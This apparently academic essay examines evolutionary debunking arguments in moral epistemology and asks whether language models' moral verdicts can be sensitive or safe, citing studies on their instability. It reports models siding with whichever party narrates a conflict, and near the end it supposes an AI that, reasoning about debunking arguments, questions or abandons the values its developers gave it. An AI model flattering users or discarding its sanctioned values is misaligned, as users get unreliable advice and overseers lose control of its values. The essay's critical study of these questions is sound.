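Walter Sinnott-Armstrong claims that arithmetical facts help explain our arithmetical beliefs, at least in simple cases. In *Moral Skepticisms* (2006), he says that evolution led people to believe that 2 + 3 = 5 because those who believed that 2 + 3 = 4 would not have survived, and that they would not have survived because 2 + 3 really is 5. Someone who sees two lions go behind one bush and three behind another, and thinks that makes four, may come out of hiding when four have left and one remains. The corresponding claim about morality is much less plausible, for the reason Street gave in the case of returning favours.

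Clarke-Doane answers that what matters to someone hiding from lions is how many lions there are, and we can state that without mentioning numbers as objects. We can say that there is a lion, and another lion, and so on up to five. It then follows by logic alone that if two lions are behind one bush and three others are behind another, there are five lions in all. So perhaps the lions and logic explain why our ancestors came to think as they did, and we don't need the fact about numbers to explain it.

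If Leng is right that our concept of number ties facts about numbers to facts about how many things there are, this would help Sinnott-Armstrong, but only with the kind of arithmetic that people use for counting lions. Accepting the axiom of choice never helped anyone survive. Mathematicians might have kept such axioms because they are useful to science, and the axioms might be useful because they are true, but both steps need an argument. So some mathematics probably passes the explanationist test more easily than morality does, while a good deal of it probably does no better.

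A non-naturalist could adapt Quine and Putnam's indispensability argument. Enoch argues that normative truths are indispensable when we deliberate about what to do, and that this justifies us in believing in them, just as the indispensability of protons to science justifies us in believing in protons. This may be a good reason to believe that there are normative truths. But it doesn't make them part of the explanation of what we believe, so it doesn't answer the explanationist's objection.

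### What a non-naturalist could offer

She might say that moral facts explain some of our beliefs without causing them. Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, distinguishes two views of moral judgement. On one, we always rely on something in between, such as a feeling of disgust or an intuition, and natural selection may have given us the same feelings whatever the moral truth was. On the other, which he calls rationalism, a moral truth can be directly present to us in thought, without a feeling or intuition in between. The truth could then be part of the insight, and so part of why we believe it.

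Korman and Locke say that their argument doesn't rule out views like this. Lutz's condition does seem to rule them out, because it requires a mental state that we could be in even if the belief were false, and nobody can have a direct insight into something false. A rationalist will say that this makes his condition too narrow.

The harder question is whether we have such insights. In 1850, Ruth's cousins in Kentucky presumably felt that they could just see that slavery was permissible. If Ruth had an insight and they only seemed to have one, the difference may not have been apparent to anyone involved. Another question is how we came to be able to grasp facts that have no effects. Bogardus thinks that rationalism doesn't fit with naturalism about the world in general, and that people who accept this kind of naturalism should worry about evolutionary arguments, while those who reject it need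 not.

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau offer a different way for moral facts to explain our beliefs. They think that some moral truths are non-natural and conceptual, so that someone who denied them would have misunderstood the words. If so, we might know them in the way we know that bachelors are unmarried. Lutz has two doubts about this. First, a person who thinks that killing is good seems morally confused, but she doesn't seem confused about concepts, as someone who believes in married bachelors is. Second, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau take concepts to be abstract objects outside our minds, so facts about concepts aren't part of what makes up our thoughts, and something would still have to connect those facts to our beliefs.

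Another possibility is a third-factor explanation like Enoch's, in which survival plays the same part as the fire that explains both the smoke and your belief in the smoke. Korman and Locke reply with another story about Jack. He learns in an ordinary way that someone has just fired a proton through a cloud chamber. Without looking, he infers that there is a streak in the chamber, and he is right. The proton explains both the streak and his belief, but if he knows where he got the idea that protons cause streaks, he should not believe that there is a streak.

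I think Jack's inference fails because it depends on a general belief about protons and streaks that has no connection with either. Your inference from the fire depends on a general belief about fires and smoke that you hold because of fires and smoke. The realist's inference depends on the belief that survival is good, and on her view nothing about goodness explains why she believes that. So if explanationism is right, her third-factor explanation needs a further connection that she doesn't have. But if she is answering Field or Bhogal, who want the match explained, she may assume that survival is good, and the explanation might succeed. Lutz agrees that it can answer objections about what her theory leaves unexplained, but not objections about what we can know.

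Finally, she could reject the condition. Nobody has yet stated it in a way that clearly gives the right results about tomorrow's sunset, Nadia's planet and the laws of logic, so she can fairly refuse to give up her moral beliefs because of it. She could also accept it as a condition on knowledge but deny that we lose our justification when we learn that we don't meet it. We would then have justified moral beliefs but no moral knowledge, which many realists would find disappointing.

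Korman and Locke think Jack's case clearly shows that some condition of this kind must be right, even if we can't yet say exactly which. A realist who rejects every version still has to explain what is wrong with Jack's belief.

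## Which conditions a trained AI's moral verdicts could meet

Suppose Lena promised to drive her brother to the airport but went to a concert instead, and he missed his flight. Someone tells a chatbot this story and asks whether Lena acted wrongly, and it answers that she did. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of human writing to continue text. Developers then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, usually by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rated highly.

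We can split this verdict, like Paul's, into a description and a principle. The description is that Lena broke a promise to go to a concert, and her brother missed his flight as a result. The principle, which we assume is necessarily true, is that it is wrong to break a promise merely to enjoy oneself when the person it was made to is relying on it. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that they do if some of their internal states play the causal role that beliefs play in us. We can ask the same questions about a model's verdicts either way.

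The philosophers who developed these conditions mostly had people in mind, and the researchers who test language models have usually studied other questions, such as whether the models agree with us. Their experiments show how certain models behaved. Any conclusions about sensitivity, safety or undermining are further inferences that the experimenters did not draw.

### Agreement with people

A model's moral verdicts often match ours because it learned from what people write, which includes a good deal about moral matters such as broken promises. If a chatbot and a group of ordinary people gave the same verdict in a hundred cases, the match would be as striking as the one between Baras's coins, but the chatbot's training would explain it.

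Training alone doesn't explain why the model's verdicts match the moral facts, because the match also depends on people being right. Explaining it by training repeats Linnebo's Boring Explanation, with the model learning from Jones as Jones learned from his teachers. So a realist who can answer Field's challenge for human beings can probably answer it for the model too, but if she can't answer it for human beings, the model's training won't help her.

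A model that usually agrees with people can also be more or less accurate than they are. Suppose people answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and a model gives the same answer as they do 90 per cent of the time. The model is right 70 per cent of the time if it disagrees only where people are right, and 90 per cent of the time if it disagrees only where they are wrong.

On Baras's view, if the principle about promises is necessary and training made it highly probable that the model would apply it, we have explained why the model got it right. But a company that trained a model to condemn eating with the left hand could say the same about that model's verdicts.

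*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 (75 per cent) compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of experts or of a crowd of volunteers. Only 28 (41 per cent) tested whether the judgements were consistent, and 10 (15 per cent) tested whether they were at least reasonable. Snoswell and his colleagues doubt that any such standard can serve as the truth, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions and there is often no single correct answer. A realist need not accept this last claim, since people can reasonably disagree about a question that has a correct answer, but she should agree that a crowd's opinion doesn't settle what that answer is.

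The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares the answers of several families of models with people's preferences. People preferred, for example, to spare fit people over less fit ones, as Oh and Demberg (2025) note in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. A model that treated both alike would agree less with people, but few of us would say it had made a moral mistake.

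### Changing the facts that matter

On the standard account of counterpossibles, the principle about promises passes the sensitivity test automatically. It would pass even if the developers had decided by coin toss whether to train the model to accept it.

The verdict that Lena acted wrongly is contingent, so we can test it. If she had not acted wrongly, perhaps she would have kept her promise, or been in hospital that day, or her brother would have told her he preferred to take the train. We can give the chatbot each version and see whether its verdict changes.

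This test assumes that the user would have told the chatbot about the difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) point out in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that these systems judge dilemmas as people present them and cannot investigate what they leave out. If Lena's brother had released her from her promise and the user didn't know, the chatbot would have condemned her anyway. It would then be in the same position as Paul, who didn't know about Marta's promise to her cousin. A chatbot can ask for more information, but only 3 of the 69 papers in Snoswell's survey tested whether models can tell when they need it.

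One of Oh and Demberg's experiments resembles a test of sensitivity. In it, a driverless car can either kill the people on a crossing or swerve and spare them. The option that spared them came first about half the time, so a model could not score well by always choosing the same position. Oh and Demberg report high accuracy across different wordings of the question, so the answers seem to have depended on who would die, which is a fact that matters. The experiment assumed, surely rightly, that sparing people is the correct answer, but it did not test this.

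Models seem to do worse when the person asking is involved in the conflict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports results on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that includes conflicts told from each side's point of view. In 45.3 per cent of cases, the model sided with the narrator whichever side was telling the story. If a chatbot sides with Lena when she tells the story and with her brother when he does, its verdict depends on who is asking rather than on who was in the wrong. It would tell Lena she had done nothing wrong even if she had, so its verdict fails the sensitivity condition.

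### Changing the facts that don't matter

Whether the verdict about Lena is safe depends on how easily the model could have gone wrong about her or a similar case. Researchers can test some of the close possibilities by rewording the question, swapping the order of the options or changing their labels, none of which makes a moral difference. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is false, and the model could easily have given it.

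Kazuhiro Takemoto asked language models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" in Moral Machine dilemmas, and concluded that their preferences were largely in line with ours. Oh and Demberg repeated the study with one of his models, Llama 2 7B, and got nearly identical results. But when they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

Oh and Demberg also found that the original scenarios put the option that spared more people first about three times as often as second. A model that simply preferred "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour saving more lives. They corrected this and gave four models 50,000 dilemmas in 16 versions each, using both sets of labels and small changes such as turning an instruction into a question.

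| Model | Answers that changed when the two cases swapped places | Answers that changed with the labels "(A)" and "(B)" | Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.7% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 38.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1% | 36.4% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3% | 19.8% | 12.61% |

Sixteen coin tosses all come out the same way about 0.003 per cent of the time, so the largest model did far better than chance. It was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving people rather than pets. But for most of the dilemmas, a trivial change could alter its answer. Llama 2 often refused to answer, for instance because both cases involved deaths. Oh and Demberg thought refusing was a good response in principle, but they had to leave refusals out of their count.

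These are old models, and the dilemmas are much stranger than Lena's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are more capable, though they too have since been replaced. Removing a sentence, adding one or changing a trivial detail changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. This is mostly noise, since the models gave a different verdict 4 to 13 per cent of the time when asked exactly the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view, for instance in the third person, changed 24.3 per cent.

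Changing the instructions made an even bigger difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied, for example, whether the model had to explain itself before or after giving its verdict. Verdicts under different structured instructions agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time.

Verdicts changed most often in morally ambiguous cases. Lena's case doesn't seem ambiguous, so the verdict about her may well be stable even if many others aren't. Its safety depends on whether the ambiguous cases are similar enough to hers to be relevant.

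Small models' moral verdicts can be unstable even in clear cases. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, irrelevant passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. In scenarios where one option was clearly better, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose it by more than 30 per cent on average. For GPT-4.1, the passages had no significant effect on two of the three sets of questions. If a model's chance of giving the right answer falls from 95 to 65 per cent, that answer is still the more likely one, but the model could easily give the wrong one.

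Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two biases that affect safety in different ways. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation. In the dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. So a model may answer "no" both to someone who asks whether she should report her employer and to someone who asks whether she should keep quiet. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday conflicts from Reddit.

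The tendency to answer "no" makes verdicts unsafe, because the user could easily have put the question the other way round and got the opposite verdict. The bias towards inaction need not make verdicts unstable. When standing by is wrong, a model with this bias may give the same false verdict however the user words the question.

These experiments measure how stable a model's verdicts are or how well they agree with people's, not whether they are true. Instability can show that verdicts are unsafe, but a stable verdict is safe only if it is true. Jan's computer, which was stuck on "prime", would have given the same answer under any labels. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports that further training reduced how often a model changed its answer to hard dilemmas when the options swapped places, from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. But when a dilemma was told from both points of view, the model still sided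 with the narrator each time about as often as before (44.0 per cent), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (up from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent).

The experimenters also need some moral views to decide which changes are irrelevant. In one of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's variations, the narrator admits to having reacted the same way before, and the models then blame the narrator more. The experimenters treat the admission as a persuasive cue, but if Lena often breaks her promises, that may well affect how much we should blame her.

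### Whether the training could easily have been different

A realist can argue that our core moral beliefs are safe because natural selection was bound to give them to us. This argument doesn't carry over directly to a language model, since its developers could have trained it to approve of what Lena did. People can also alter a model's verdicts after training, and *CounterMoral* (2026) is a benchmark for methods of doing so. In one of its examples, the edit replaces the judgement that confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability with the judgement that it demonstrates self-incrimination.

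But something a person could have done isn't always something that could easily have happened. Parents could bring up a child to enjoy cruelty, but hardly any come close to doing so. A company whose chatbot approved of killing people for fun would probably lose its customers and have to withdraw it. The company's staff and customers are human, and humans wrote most of the chatbot's training text. If humans were bound to condemn killing for fun, a chatbot they made for one another was very likely to condemn it too. The evolutionary argument may therefore apply to chatbots indirectly, but only for the same small core of moral views.

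Outside that core, the developers' choices matter more. In their last study, Cheung and her colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot was biased towards inaction and towards "no". The version without fine-tuning was not, and neither was Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. So these biases seem to come from what the developers and users thought a good chatbot would say, and the verdicts might have been different if those ideas had been somewhat different. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ask whether cognitive biases in general come from the original training, from fine-tuning or from random variation between training runs. If a moral verdict depended on random variation, it could easily have been different.

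How much this matters depends on what we count as the model's method, as it did for Ruth. If the method is to run this finished model on exactly this text, it doesn't matter how else the company might have trained it. If the method is to run the finished model on any story like Lena's, the experiments with rewording and relabelling are relevant. And if the method is to do whatever the company trains its models to do, we also have to consider the other models the company could easily have produced.

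It seems most natural for someone deciding whether to trust a particular chatbot to consider the finished model and a range of similar stories, because she isn't relying on models the company never released. But she might still think it lucky that the company released this one, just as it seemed lucky that Ruth's parents settled in Ohio.

We can't rerun human evolution, but developers can retrain a model with different data or a different random starting point and count how many of its moral verdicts change. The count would show how easily training could have led to other verdicts, but not whether training is part of the method the model uses to reach them.

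### What would undermine the verdict

A user who takes a chatbot's word on a moral question may have a justification she could lose, even if the chatbot has none. She is in the same position as you were when you took Abe's word about the bridge. We can ask what she might learn about the chatbot's training that should make her stop trusting its verdict.

According to modal security, evidence can undermine a user's trust in a model's verdict about promises only if it gives her reason to doubt that the verdict is sensitive or safe. She might learn that the verdict changes when the options swap places, that the people who rated the model's answers did so at random, or that the company nearly adopted guidelines that gave promises little weight. Learning that the model began by predicting text, or that its developers wanted a product that would sell, would not be enough, because neither fact by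 itself suggests that the model could easily have gone wrong about promises.

An explanationist would ask whether the wrongness of breaking promises has any explanatory connection to the verdict. If moral facts help explain what people believe, as some naturalists and rationalists think, they may also help explain what people write, and so what a model learns. Training would then be a little like learning from testimony. If the user learned that the developers had rewarded only flattering answers, she might reasonably suspect that the verdict was no longer connected to the moral facts in this way.

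If moral facts explain nothing, as non-naturalists think, there was never an explanatory connection between moral facts and moral beliefs that training a chatbot could break. An explanationist would say that a non-naturalist doesn't need to examine the chatbot's training, because what she already accepts about her own moral beliefs undermines them, and the chatbot's verdicts depend on beliefs like hers.

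The two views disagree most clearly about a stable model with an odd history. Suppose the founder of an AI company has been obsessed with promises ever since a friend let him down. He has never wondered whether it is wrong to break them, but he could not easily have released a chatbot that made excuses for people who do. If the principle about promises is necessary, the verdict about Lena may be sensitive and safe. A defender of modal security then has to say that learning about the founder does not undermine the verdict, while an explanationist says that it does. As with the hypnotist, the defender's claim is hard to accept if the user has no other reason to believe the principle. But most users already think it is wrong to break promises and only want help applying this to a case, so learning about the founder would take away less of their justification.

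Explanationists should also care whether the model condemned Lena because she broke her promise. We can't assume that the model's own explanation is accurate. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses the problem that nothing in the design of language models guarantees that their moral outputs come from anything like the reasoning they seem to reflect, which Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem". *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classifies models' justifications by stages of moral development. Most human adults are around stage 4, but the models' justifications clustered at the highest stages regardless of model size. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices, which suggests that the justifications did not lead to the choices.

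*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, since a mere imitation of reasoning should fail under such questioning. However, it notes that the most advanced models can now out-persuade expert human debaters, which might make a bad justification hard to recognise. A simpler check is to change the story. If the chatbot condemns Lena when she breaks her promise but not when she keeps it, the broken promise is probably part of why it condemns her, whatever reasons it gives. So a test of sensitivity can also provide evidence of an explanatory connection. But that connection is between the verdict and the broken promise, and an explanationist will still ask whether the wrongness of breaking it helps explain the verdict.

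### Debunking arguments and alignment

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider what debunking arguments mean for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right values. If evolution has given us mistaken values, aligning AI with them might only pass on our mistakes. Dale and Saad don't claim that the debunking arguments are sound.

On the most ambitious version of the argument, our values are so badly mistaken that we can't even make a reasonable guess about the right ones. Dale and Saad argue that we can't avoid this problem by telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because our judgement that it should do this is also a value judgement, so the argument applies to it too. More modest arguments would only change which values we aim for. For example, if we disregard animals and digital minds only because our ancestors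 favoured their own group, we may have reason to stop.

Dale and Saad also worry about how an AI would respond if it took these arguments seriously. It would know that humans helped choose its values, that natural selection shaped those humans, and that people often influence others in ways that have little to do with the truth. It might then question any attempt to align it with human values. Hiding the arguments from it probably wouldn't work, because a capable system could find them or work them out itself.

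If developers train an AI to accept every debunking argument, it may quickly abandon the values they gave it. They could try to train it to accept only the good ones, but philosophers disagree about which those are, so any set of training examples would be controversial. Dale and Saad think it is better for an AI to change its values too little in response to such arguments than too much. Almost any powerful AI could become dangerous if it handled these arguments badly, though handling them well wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe.

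Debunking is sometimes described as showing that a process doesn't track the truth, which could mean that it fails a sensitivity, safety or explanatory condition. The difference might matter to an AI that reasons about its own values. If the AI accepted modal security, learning that people had chosen its values would not be enough to undermine them, but learning that those people could easily have chosen different values might be. If it accepted explanationism, becoming convinced that moral facts explain nothing might be enough to undermine its values.

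Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which acts only if its members show a high level of agreement. In their example, developers adapt three copies of GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The developers then show the copies made-up evidence that seems to debunk our belief that dying early is bad, and the copies vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one copy votes against the killing. Dale and Saad hope that members with different outlooks will be misled by different arguments. But three copies of one model learned from the same text and may share mistakes unrelated to their assigned outlooks. Dale and Saad also suggest varying the members' training data and design, which would probably be better.

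### Whether AI could confirm our moral beliefs

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) thinks that the apparent ethics of current models is only an extension of their designers' ethics. Lu says an AI would have its own ethics if it could work out which principles to follow, intend to act on them and revise them on reflection. Lu compares Deep Blue, which won at chess by searching huge numbers of moves using rules people had given it, with AlphaGo and its successors. These later programs learned Go partly or wholly by playing against themselves, and discovered strategies that professional players now study.

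Even if an AI had its own ethics in Lu's sense, it might not have moral knowledge. We can tell that AlphaGo's moves are good because they win games. If an AI proposed a new moral principle, we would have no comparable way to check it, at least if non-naturalists are right that moral facts have no effects.

We might be reassured if such an AI came to agree with us. Sekatskaya considers the possibility that an AI will arrive at our moral values by itself, either because moral realism is true or because evolution tends to produce similar moralities. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) discusses what it would mean if AI systems found the same patterns in very different ethical traditions. According to the paper, these patterns might reflect objective moral facts, but they might also be projections of our own attitudes, or reflect facts about human well-being and how societies work.

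If the systems learned from human writing, their agreement with us would be weak evidence of moral truth. Asking five chatbots about Lena would be like asking five friends when the train leaves after they have all read the same timetable. Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from an AI that had never learned what people think about morality, but something other than moral truth might still explain it. Agents who deal with one another repeatedly may do better if they keep their promises, so they may come to condemn promise-breaking whether or not it is wrong.

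A non-naturalist can't explain such agreement by saying that moral facts caused it. But she could take it as a sign that we could not easily have thought otherwise about promises, which would help her argue that our belief about them is safe if true.
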